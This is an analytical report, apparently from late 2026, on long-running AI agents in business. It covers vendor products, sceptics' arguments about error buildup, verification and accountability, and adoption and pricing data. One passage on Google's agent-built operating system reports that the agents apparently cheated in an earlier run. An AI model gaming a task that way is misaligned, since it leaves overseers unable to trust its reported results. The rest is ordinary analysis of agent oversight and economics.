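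However, the savings from the new prices are largest in long sessions, such as a coding agent's overnight run, and the agents that vendors advertise for weeks of work mostly run in short ones. A sales agent that waits three weeks for a reply and starts each short run from brief notes would probably save closer to the 40% for typical work.

### What the companies offer

The sellers use "long-running" for quite different things, and some of the most ambitious products are not yet on general sale.

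| Product or plan | Longest span promised | What the agent may do alone | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Hunter | "Weeks and months" | Plan, research and carry out approved actions; customers can require approval for anything that reaches a buyer | In pilot in mid-October; Salesforce had promised general sale in November |
| Bedrock Managed Agents, from AWS and OpenAI | "Hours, days, weeks, years" | Act within the permissions the customer sets for each agent | Public preview |
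| Claude Managed Agents, from Anthropic | "Hours" in one session; repeated runs on a schedule | Use the tools and systems the customer permits | Launched in April; AWS's version in preview since 1 December |
| Always-on agents built with Claude | Indefinite | Act within permissions set by the developer | A design for developers to build |
| OpenAI Dots | "24/7", with no end date | Watch accounts, browse, send email and make purchases through connected accounts | On sale |
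| Cursor's goal command, for coding | Until the agent meets the goal | Cursor's agents can repair failed tests and answer automated comments on their code | Released in August |
| xAI's Macrohard | A whole software company, with no end date | In principle, everything such a company does | Announced in August 2025 |

Hunter's release seems to have slipped. Rijo (2026) reported in *Salesforce's Hunter agent gets Demandbase intent data with no extra contract* that Hunter was still in pilot on 18 October, when Salesforce added outside data on which businesses might be ready to buy but gave no price or date for general release. Salesforce does not appear to have announced a general release by early December. The delay matters for other products too, because Hunter is the first agent to use Salesforce's new long-horizon runtime, the software that keeps a plan going between sessions, and the company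 intends to move other agents onto it and eventually let customers build their own.

Salesforce leaves customers to decide how independent Hunter will be. On its product page, it promises that salespeople "maintain full control" and that a customer can require their approval before Hunter sends an email or a proposal. Hunter can then plan for months, but it can't contact a buyer without permission. If the customer doesn't require approval, Hunter is much more autonomous and riskier. Customers would need to know how to choose between these settings, but as Rijo noted in September, Salesforce did not specify in its announcement how they set the thresholds for approval. It also did not explain what happens when a long-running plan conflicts with a change in the customer records, which must happen all the time in sales.

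AWS makes the largest promise. *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, as expecting agents to run for "hours, days, weeks, years". But Wood sees customers moving from large, general-purpose agents to many small, specialised ones, perhaps one for each task, employee, customer or transaction. Customers would pay for these agents only when they use them.

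An agent for a single transaction is finished when the transaction is. An agent for a single customer could last for years if the customer stays that long, but it might only answer unrelated questions about invoices. Wood's prediction may therefore come true without any agent pursuing a difficult objective for more than a few hours. Jay Modh, who runs a company that resells and supports AWS services, expects any large business to have millions of agents, and told Haranas that these would be "nonpersistent" and "come up, go down".

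AWS's product is also less ambitious than Wood's prediction. In April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) promised reliable steering of "long-running tasks", with a separate identity for each agent and a log of each action. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) still described the service as a public preview, for agents that "maintain context across longer tasks". The product page, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, offers help with "long-running assignments". A business could reasonably buy the service on those terms, but they promise far less than an agent that pursues a goal for years.

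AWS limits how long a session can last on AgentCore, the platform on which its customers run agents. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reports a limit of eight hours on the original version and fourteen days on a newer option. An objective can outlast either kind of session. The fourteen-day sessions suit agents that do heavy work almost continuously, which an agent with a long objective may not do. InfoQ cites a cost analysis in which the newer option becomes cheaper only when an agent keeps the processor about 24% busy. A sales agent that works for 1.4% of the quarter falls far below that, so it would probably be cheaper to run it on the eight-hour version and wake it when needed.

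Microsoft's Foundry hosted agents offer something similar. Each session has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with lasting file storage, and the service restores the agent's earlier state after an idle period or a restart. This lets an agent return to unfinished work, but the customer still has to supply a model and instructions that can keep it making useful progress beyond the first week.

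Anthropic makes a more modest promise than AWS. Its *Claude Managed Agents* offers sessions that run autonomously "for hours" and keep their progress if the connection drops. In a research preview feature, the customer defines success, and Claude assesses its own work and keeps trying until it meets that definition. This is closer to pursuing an objective than a daily schedule is, though it depends on Claude recognising its own failures. For the AWS version, oaoage's examples include modernising old systems, responding to security incidents and collecting evidence for an audit. Most of these jobs have a natural end, and a person can inspect the result when the agent stops.

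OpenAI sells Dots to individuals as well as businesses. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that subscribers paying $20 a month gained access on 2 December, after a September launch for people on more expensive plans. Meta's Muse is a direct competitor. A dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through any account its user connects. These are broad permissions for an agent that acts without waiting for a prompt. Salesforce describes more modest business uses, such as keeping a meeting briefing up to date. West Monroe, a consulting firm that Salesforce quotes, says the new partnership's products save more than 13,000 hours a year by automating weekly reports, but it is only "starting to use" Dots to anticipate what clients need.

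Programmers can already buy agents with standing objectives. Moore reports that Cursor, a coding tool, introduced a command in August that holds a goal until the agent meets it, and that its agents can resume work when something happens to the code they monitor. That month, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, so that a goal left waiting prompts a check-in after thirty minutes. Moore objects that the companies released these long-running features before adequate supervision, spending limits and records of what agents had done, although the same releases added some controls on what an agent can access. Coding is probably the safest place to try such agents, because a programmer can usually reject a bad change before it affects anyone, whereas a sales agent can't take back an email.

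### Plans for companies run by agents

Some AI executives want to go beyond selling AI coworkers. In August 2025, Elon Musk invited people to join xAI, his AI company, and help build a "purely AI software company" called Macrohard. He reasoned that companies such as Microsoft make mostly software, so it should be possible in principle to simulate them entirely with AI. The name is a joke about Microsoft, but Musk said the project was real.

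By March 2026, Musk was describing Macrohard, also called Digital Optimus, as a joint project between xAI and Tesla. Its agents would operate a computer as an office worker does, by watching the screen and using the keyboard and mouse. He still claimed that the system could in principle do the work of entire companies. But running a software company takes much more than the ability to use any program on a computer. For years, the agents would also have to decide which products to make, notice when customers disliked them, and stop spending money on the failures.

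Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the economist Tyler Cowen in late 2025 that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. He thought AI could mostly run a whole division of OpenAI within a few years, but expected AI to become good at most of the decisions before society became comfortable with the idea. This was an ambition, and he set no date for handing over his own job, which he still held at the time of the partnership announcement of 2 December 2026.

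A company with an AI chief executive would still have people at the top. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the law requires every director to be a natural person. A human board could let an agent make nearly all the decisions and still have the power to dismiss it, as it can a human chief executive. "Run by AI" could therefore describe anything from an agent that recommends a budget to one that hires, fires and spends without asking for approval. Experimenters have already put agents in charge of a few small shops, but the stakes there are far lower than at OpenAI, and a shop owner can check the cash and intervene early.

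The products on sale are also built on a principle that makes an agent-run company difficult. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, said at the December conference, "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." That is sensible advice for a business deploying a sales agent, but a large part of a chief executive's job is deciding who may spend money, sign contracts and see confidential information. An agent that ran a company would have to make those decisions for other agents and for people, and a board that followed Rungta's rule would still have to decide how much authority the agent could pass on.

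## The sceptics' case that long unsupervised work is oversold

Sceptics can accept that agents are useful and still doubt that a business should leave one alone for weeks. Their strongest case is that agents are worth using on jobs with clear limits, where a person or a program checks the result before anyone relies on it. Boston Consulting Group found some support for this in September 2026. *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend* (Blake, 2026) reports that nearly half of companies now get meaningful value from AI, up from roughly 5% in 2025, mostly from narrow uses they can measure closely.

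Several sceptics each make part of the case, and the broadest part comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies, rather than to a separate species. They expect slow economic change because, after a model gains an ability, companies must still build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. They repeated this point in May 2026 in a newsletter that shares the essay's name. On this view, even if a model could manage a sales quarter tomorrow, companies might not let it do so for years.

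Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, doubts that agents are reliable enough. Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on buying technology, doubts that many agent projects are worth their cost. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, once doubted that agents could do an employee's job but has partly changed his mind.

### Errors build up over long work

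The longer a job lasts, the more chances an agent has to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. In June 2025, Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said that models could not yet achieve complex business goals on their own or "follow nuanced instructions over time" (Gartner, 2025).

Karpathy was blunter that October, when he rejected talk of a "year of agents" and predicted a decade of agents instead in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He defined an agent as something a company could employ like a member of staff or an intern, and said people did not use Claude or Codex that way "because they just don't work". He said the agents lacked intelligence, could not use a computer well enough and did not remember what people told them. His ten-year forecast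 was a guess, based on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field succeed or fail. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that Karpathy's definition of an agent was stricter than his own.

Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within three months. He concluded that Claude and Codex had crossed a threshold of coherence in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In a February post that Willison (2026) quoted, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes how one agent built him a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, solving problems as it went. He said the same job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He later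 told an interviewer that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the agent (Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*). Karpathy now has an interest in Claude's success, but he changed his mind months before he joined Anthropic in May (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026).

His experience supports the builders' main reply, that errors accumulate only if nothing repairs them and that agents now find and repair many of their own. But a half-hour coding job is still far less than the work of the employee he described in October.

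Google offered a much larger example in May 2026, when it announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the announcement left out a lot. The "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Google had software that killed and restarted stuck agents, and in an earlier run the agents had apparently cheated, but the company did not report how many attempts it made or what it counted as human intervention. It released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents copied one of the many student operating systems online. Yet the same critics concluded that the experiment adds to mounting evidence that agents can make progress on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused.

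Self-repair is harder in sales, because an agent that misjudges a customer gets no error message.

### A 50% success rate suits a researcher better than a business

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's 50% time horizons do not measure reliable performance at all. A reader commented on his post that this matters less to researchers who review every result, since they can keep the good half and throw away the rest. The reader estimated that a business that sends results straight to customers needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%.

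The reader did not derive these numbers, but a simple calculation shows where they could come from. Suppose that a successful action earns a business *V* and a failed one costs it *L*. If nobody checks the agent's work, the agent is worth using only when its success rate *p* satisfies

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*V* + *L*)

If a failure costs as much as a success earns, the agent needs to succeed just over half the time to make money. The threshold rises to 95% when a failure costs 19 times as much, and to 99.9% when it costs 999 times as much. So no single success rate makes agents ready for business. An agent can often be wrong when it suggests possible customers, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes, but not when it signs contracts.

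Builders answer that failed attempts are cheap, so the agent can try again. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 97% of the time. But a person or an automatic check has to pick out the success. If a check passes every good result and one in ten of the bad ones, about 9% of the results that pass will be bad, however many times the agent tries. To reduce that to 1%, the check must catch 99% of the bad results. Repetition therefore helps most where checking is already very good, as it is for code with thorough tests. Even there, the price of one successful run can mislead. Google deserves credit for publishing its costs, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, but nobody can work out what a success costs without knowing the number of earlier attempts.

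An average success rate also doesn't show how an agent fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and severity of the consequences, and warns that more capable agents are not automatically more reliable. Suppose two agents each mishandle 10% of orders, one at random and the other only when the customer pays in a foreign currency. A company could give foreign-currency orders to a person and trust the second agent with the rest, but it would have to check all of the first agent's work.

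### Checking takes longer as the work gets longer

A reviewer can check a ten-minute job by almost redoing it, but checking three weeks of work may require finding out why the agent rejected an option in the first week and whether that reason still holds.

Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck for what the company's agents produce. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At that rate, an agent works for only two hours of a ten-hour session, so doubling its speed would save only one hour.

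The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is full-time work for more than ten people.

Nobody reads everything the agents produce. Employees build tools to monitor agents, and the share of their interactive sessions spent managing agents has risen from 10% to 22%. Some have one agent review another's output or sort the other agents' requests for attention. The agents are bad at judging which requests are urgent, and one engineer compared them to children who worry as much about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger.

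A seller could use the same waiting times to argue for removing the person, if automatic checks catch the mistakes. Anthropic has some evidence that this works for code. Engineers who adopted agents added much more code than those who did not, and the company deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than code written by people, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Adoption was not random, so the engineers who used agents may have differed from the others in other ways. A more serious problem is that the finding covers only the mistakes people notice, and engineers who can't read most of the code will probably notice fewer.

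### Someone has to answer for the result

If an agent promises a discount that a company can't afford, the customer will complain to the company. Gartner (2026) quotes another of its analysts, Shiva Varma, as saying that accountability stays with the organisation even when agents act too fast for people to oversee.

Gartner sorts agents into four levels of autonomy. Agents at the first level only read information, those at the second recommend actions, those at the third act after a person approves each action, and those at the fourth act alone within set limits. Varma warns that tired or hurried people stop examining what they approve, which creates "a false sense of safety". Someone who approves two hundred actions in an afternoon is responsible for them on paper but may not know what the agent did. Blake (2026) reports in *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall* that the consulting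 firm Thoughtworks calls this "human in the loop theater".

Builders can point out that managers already answer for work they don't see; a sales director, for example, does not read every email her staff send. Vendors can also supply many of the controls Gartner recommends for fully autonomous agents, such as continuous monitoring, a quick way to undo actions and "circuit breakers" that stop an agent when it crosses a threshold.

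This reply is right in principle, because someone can be accountable for a decision without approving it in advance. In practice, though, a sales director has advantages that an agent's supervisor may lack. Her staff mostly make different mistakes, while 2,000 copies of one model might offend 2,000 customers in the same way on the same morning. A circuit breaker also needs something to measure, so it can stop an agent that spends more than $5,000 but can't easily stop one that is gradually annoying a customer.

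### Ordinary automation sold as agents

In its 2025 announcement, Gartner also accused many vendors of "agent washing", or renaming existing chatbots, assistants and automation software as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. Gartner did not publish a list or a method with the announcement, so the number is hard to check. Verma added that many of the jobs marketed as suitable for agents don't need one.

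Adding a language model to a program that emails a sales report every Monday may improve the report, but the program still can't change its plan when sales collapse. A buyer can test for this limitation by asking the vendor to show what the product does when something unexpected happens halfway through a job.

Builders accused of relabelling chatbots as agents reasonably answer that customers care about results and that the same model can now power both a simple assistant and a capable agent. Relabelling is more of a problem for measuring demand, because revenue from renamed chatbots is not evidence that customers want software to pursue goals for months.

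### Gartner's cancellation forecast

In the same announcement, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Hayashi, an analyst at Gartner's Japanese branch, repeated the forecast and its reasons at a conference in August 2026. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) reports that he also warned of unexpected bills as vendors move from fixed fees to charges based on use. He compared agents to cars whose engines have improved faster than their brakes, and advised companies to run them in an environment isolated from live systems. A sales agent isolated from live systems can't contact customers, so that advice would rule out much of what the vendors propose.

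Gartner's forecast that 40% of projects will be cancelled is weaker evidence against long-running agents than it looks. A company might cancel a project because it costs too much, even if the agent worked for weeks without trouble, and cancelling an experiment is often sensible. Gartner's announcement did not define a project or compare the 40% with the usual cancellation rate for new software. Many projects can also fail while the market grows quickly. Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, and Blake reports that it now projects a 139% rise in spending on agentic AI in 2026, to $206.5 billion.

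In May 2026, Gartner predicted that 40% of enterprises would demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027, after incidents revealed gaps in their governance. This forecast is separate from its earlier one because it counts companies rather than projects, so a company that demotes one agent out of fifty would presumably count.

### The claims of 2025 a year later

Karpathy's statement that agents don't work is out of date for coding. Verma's doubt that models can follow instructions over time is also out of date, at least where an agent can test its own work. Her doubt about complex business goals has held up better. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* describes most deployments as narrow, and fully autonomous agents as not ready for most business uses. Karpathy's complaint about memory is also still partly valid, because agents now keep notes between sessions but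 don't learn from them as a new employee would.

The normal-technology view has held up better outside the AI industry than inside it. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The usual delays in adoption hardly apply to a company that builds its own tools and can reorganise itself around them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points about reliability and slow adoption but accuses them of using these to play down AI's impact. The criticism is strongest for the laboratories, because faster research there could improve the agents that every other company buys.

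### What would change the sceptics' minds

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote he gave in July, Narayanan defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He also argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, so OpenAI could announce an automated researcher in 2028 without persuading him that other jobs will soon be automated. In October, Unger and Narayanan still called some attempts to automate all human labour "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026).

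Marcus wants to see data on success rates of 95% or 99%, and progress outside coding and mathematics, two fields where computers can check the answers. He also guessed that Anthropic's Mythos model would complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the work in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online jobs. Scores well above that would count against his view that AI can fully replace only a few human jobs. Gartner's forecast will be wrong if companies keep at least 60% of their agent projects through 2027.

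A business could provide more direct evidence by assigning similar sales accounts to unsupervised agents, supervised agents and ordinary automation for several quarters. It would have to publish what Google left out, including the failed runs and every human intervention, and count the hours people spent checking and the cost of mistakes they found later. If the unsupervised agents still earned more, the sceptics' arguments about errors, success rates and checking would mostly fail, at least for that kind of work.

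The most persuasive evidence on accountability might be a contract in which a vendor agrees to cover the losses from an agent's bad quarter. If the vendor still made a profit, it would have shown that it knew how often its agents fail. Gartner (2026) predicted in April that by 2028 more than half of enterprises would stop paying for AI that only assists people and would favour platforms that commit to results.

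## What customers buy and how long they let agents work

A business can pay for an agent's results without handing the agent an objective. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, charges $1 for each potential customer that its Prospecting Agent recommends, a price it announced in April 2026. The fee covers only the recommendation, regardless of how many weeks the sale then takes.

Vendors think businesses want to hand the whole sale to agents, and sceptics doubt it. The best evidence is records of what people do with their agents. Payments come next, although companies can pay for software that nobody uses. Surveys are weaker, because the respondent may not know what the company's agents can do without permission. A vendor's account of what its customers want is weaker still.

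### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on records of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or individual actions, by agents that other businesses have built on Claude.

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the peak in early January, one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. The equivalent figure in late September was under 25 minutes. A programmer who gives Claude a hundred instructions a day would see a turn of more than 45 minutes about once every two weeks.

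These timings measure run time, so they can't settle a dispute about how many weeks or months an agent spends pursuing a goal. The sales agent that spends a quarter rescuing deals works for only ten minutes at a stretch, so it would look like a series of short jobs in Anthropic's data. It might not appear there at all, because the timings cover only interactive sessions and presumably leave out agents that a timer starts. The timings show that programmers seldom let Claude Code work alone for an hour, but they don't show how many businesses have given an agent a goal for the quarter.

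Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang" in the figures, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It argues that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas they should have jumped in length with each new model if ability were the limit. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a human nearly five hours, but warns that this measure and turn length are not directly comparable. At the fivefold speed assumed earlier for the software agent, a five-hour task would take about an hour, which is not much longer than the longest turns of around 42 minutes. The short turns may be short because users didn't trust Claude with more, or because they had only small requests.

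The way people's habits change with experience is better evidence for Anthropic's view. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who have had around ten sessions. Anthropic explains that they stop approving each step in advance and instead intervene when something goes wrong. Some of the increase in automatic approval may have other causes. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, and some people take a while to change the setting. Others who disliked working this way may have given up long before their 750th session. Even so, the pattern suggests that people delegate more once they know what an agent can do, at least when mistakes show up within minutes.

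Agents also stop to ask users for decisions. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason, accounting for 35% of these stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An objective that lasts three months would involve many more such choices, and the customer would have to make them, trust the agent to make them, or anticipate them all at the start.

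The records from other businesses' agents cover more kinds of work. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the tool calls. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, partly because approving hundreds of steps one at a time is impractical. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Anthropic's example is emailing a customer, which is a large part of a sales agent's job. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and sales accounted for a few per cent at most.

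Some of these agents probably have standing objectives. Anthropic had Claude score the actions for autonomy and risk, and the groups that scored highest for autonomy include checking that computer systems are healthy, watching an inbox for urgent messages and sending meeting reminders. An agent could do any of these for months, but it would be repeating nearly the same short job each time. All three had average risk scores below 2 on a ten-point scale. Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into sessions, so it can't tell how long any of these agents had been in service.

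In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which could mean a few long jobs or hundreds of short turns. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, describes a pattern similar to the February study's, in which most sessions were very short and the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour. More than 80% of the long turns involved little supervision.

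Anthropic's data end in April, before Cursor added its goal command, so the longest coding-agent runs are probably much longer now. OpenAI's researchers certainly let agents run longer, but they work for the company that makes the agents.

### What HubSpot's customers use and pay for

HubSpot regularly tells investors what share of its customers use agents. On HubSpot's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 5 August, chief executive Yamini Rangan said the share among "Pro+" customers, those on the company's more expensive plans, had grown from high single digits to the mid-teens since the start of the year. By the third quarter it had reached 20%, up 11 percentage points since January, according to *What HubSpot (HUBS) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Byerly, 2026).

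Broader definitions give much higher figures. In August, more than 55% of Pro+ customers were using either an agent or Breeze Assistant, which builds reports and automations on request. Huble's *70% OF HUBSPOT CUSTOMERS PLAN TO INCREASE AI SPEND* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that works with HubSpot's customers, put the share using HubSpot's built-in AI at 66% in October. Only the 20% figure covers agents alone, and it may include companies that have barely tried one.

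It is less clear whether each customer is giving agents more work. HubSpot said in August that the monthly number of agents' actions had more than tripled since January. Over the same months, the share of Pro+ customers using agents rose from about 9% to about 15%. If most of the actions came from that group, the average user's agents were doing nearly twice as much. Customers' use of credits, which they pay for agents with, suggests slower growth. By the third quarter, customers were using nearly 2.5 times as many credits a month as at the start of the year, but the share of customers using agents had grown 2.2 times, which would account for almost all of the increase. HubSpot also changed its prices in April, so credits are a poor measure of how much work agents did.

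HubSpot's own success stories are mostly about agents that do many short jobs. Sesame HR, a 400-person software company, could once answer only 70% of its support tickets. With HubSpot's Customer Agent it now covers all of them, and 60% never reach a person. The Prospecting Agent is closer to having a standing objective because it keeps watching for signs that a business is ready to buy. By August, almost 17,000 of HubSpot's 306,000 customers (between 5% and 6%) had activated it.

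Many of HubSpot's buyers are hesitating. Rangan says customers want proof of value before they commit, and want to know the cost in advance because AI bills have been unpredictable. HubSpot now lets them try agents on their own data and set spending limits. Trials of agents rose by 64% in the third quarter, yet the company expects to add less recurring revenue this year than last. It blames tighter budgets as well as AI. A customer who wants a predictable bill may be wary of an agent that decides how much work a goal needs, and would probably insist on a cap.

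Consumers have signed up for personal agents quickly. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's Muse agent in a month and a half. That total doesn't measure how long people let the agent work, since it may include both people whose agents have spent weeks on a task, such as finding a flat, and people who opened Muse once.

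### Who pays when an agent fails

AWS charges by use, so the customer pays whether or not the agent's work succeeds. HubSpot has moved two of its agents to pricing by outcome, under which, as Rangan put it, "Customers pay when the agent works." index.vn's *hubspot q1 2026 earnings highlights* explains that the Customer Agent uses credits based on the tickets it resolves, and the Prospecting Agent based on the qualified leads it recommends.

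Suppose that each attempt to resolve a ticket costs *c* to run and succeeds with probability *p*. The average running cost of one resolved ticket is then

*c* / *p*

A customer who pays by use pays this cost, which rises as the agent gets worse. If the seller instead charges a fixed price *P* for each resolved ticket, the customer pays *P* whatever the success rate, and the seller keeps *P* − *c*/*p*. The table below uses invented amounts of 30 cents for each attempt and $1 for each success. The 72% figure is the share of tickets that HubSpot says its Customer Agent resolves without passing them to a person.

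| Success rate | Running cost per resolved ticket | Seller's margin at $1 per resolved ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | $0.42 | $0.58 |
| 36% | $0.83 | $0.17 |
| 25% | $1.20 | a loss of $0.20 |

A seller who offers these terms must be fairly sure of its agent's success rate, so the offer is better evidence of reliability than a testimonial. But the terms also give the seller a reason to count doubtful cases as successes. For example, if a customer gives up and closes the chat without asking for a person, the seller might count the ticket as resolved.

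The buyer keeps the larger risks. If the agent gives a customer false information and the customer leaves, a refund of one ticket's fee would hardly matter. The $1 fee per lead has a similar limitation, because the buyer wants sales. Each new customer costs $50 in fees if one recommended lead in 50 buys, and $500 if only one in 500 does, but HubSpot earns $1 per lead either way.

Charging by outcome would be much harder for the quarter-long rescue of stalled deals than for a support ticket. The seller would have to cover the cost of 13 weeks of work before knowing which deals closed, then argue with the customer about which of them would have closed anyway. Outcome pricing therefore encourages sellers to divide a long goal into short results that both sides can count. HubSpot's prices are good evidence that customers will pay for finished tasks, but only weak evidence that they want an agent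 to pursue a long-term objective.

### How far the headline figures shrink

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on who answers the survey. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter. The Census Bureau now asks whether a business uses AI in "any of its business functions". According to the Federal Reserve (2026), it asked only about "producing goods or services" until November 2025, so comparing figures from before and after that date would exaggerate growth.

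Most American businesses are small, which keeps the Census figure low. The working paper version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. A November 2025 survey of individuals rather than firms found a higher figure, with about 41% saying they used generative AI for work (cited in Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

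The Census Bureau also asked how AI affects people's tasks. About 117,000 businesses answered these extra questions, a response rate of around 10%, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026). Of the firms using AI, 66% said they used it only to augment tasks. The most common use of generative AI was writing or editing.

That leaves about a third of the 18%, or 6% of all firms, where AI replaces some tasks or creates new ones. The summary has no separate figure for agents. Most agents that pursue objectives on their own are probably in that 6%, unless the firms using them describe them as helping staff, as vendors also tend to do.

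*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which the consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,719 people about agents between 4 May and 8 June. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* adds that they came from 97 countries, that 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and that McKinsey weighted the results by each country's share of world output. Respondents like these will report far more AI use than a sample of all American businesses, including small shops.

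McKinsey asked respondents how much their organisations were using AI agents in each business function. It defined an agent as any AI system that can plan a multi-step job and carry it out by itself, with effects in the real world. The table applies the results to four levels of delegation.

| Level | Revenue of $1 billion or more | Smaller organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI regularly in at least one function | nearly nine in ten, all sizes together | nearly nine in ten, all sizes together |
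| Uses agents, including experiments | 73% | 59% |
| of which: scaling agents in at least one function | 40% | 22% |
| Lets agents act without approval | the question does not cover this | the question does not cover this |
| Gives an agent an objective lasting weeks | the question does not cover this | the question does not cover this |

Counting only the levels of adoption that matter to the dispute cuts the headline figure by more than half at large organisations and by about three quarters at smaller ones. The share is lower still within any one department. Across all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, the lowest share.

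McKinsey defines agents by what they can do, and their owners may allow much less. An agent that plans six steps and asks permission before each one would qualify. McKinsey also asked whether organisations had determined when a person needs to check a model's output, but a company that always requires a check and one that almost never does could both answer yes.

Anthropic's figures cannot fill in the missing rows. 27% of the tool calls in its sample had no apparent human involvement, but Anthropic counted actions, nearly half of them in coding, while McKinsey counted respondents. Multiplying one percentage by the other would give a meaningless number, and it would not show how long anyone's objective lasted.

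In the survey, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. Chatbots are still far more common, with 47% of respondents scaling them across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents. The clearest change in what companies buy is in software, where nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could use coding agents to build its own.

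One respondent in five said that the cost of running AI had limited its use, although 60% expected their organisation to invest more over the next year. Michael Chui, a senior fellow at McKinsey, says in the report that companies' use of tokens has grown faster than the price of each token has fallen. These costs could slow the spread of long-running agents even among customers who want them, especially those who pay by use.

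### Objectives or tasks

Duncan Lennox, HubSpot's chief product and technology officer, says customers tell the company every day that "they just want outcomes" (Gillin, 2026, *HubSpot rebuilds its CRM platform around contextual AI*). That is probably true, but nearly all buyers want outcomes. Anthropic's report that its customers are asking for always-on agents is more specific, though it also comes from a seller. In HubSpot's redesigned product, the user describes an objective and the assistant chooses specialised agents to produce work such as proposals, reports and campaign plans. An agent could finish most of these in one session. A customer may well consider a campaign plan an outcome, even if a person then spends three months running the campaign.

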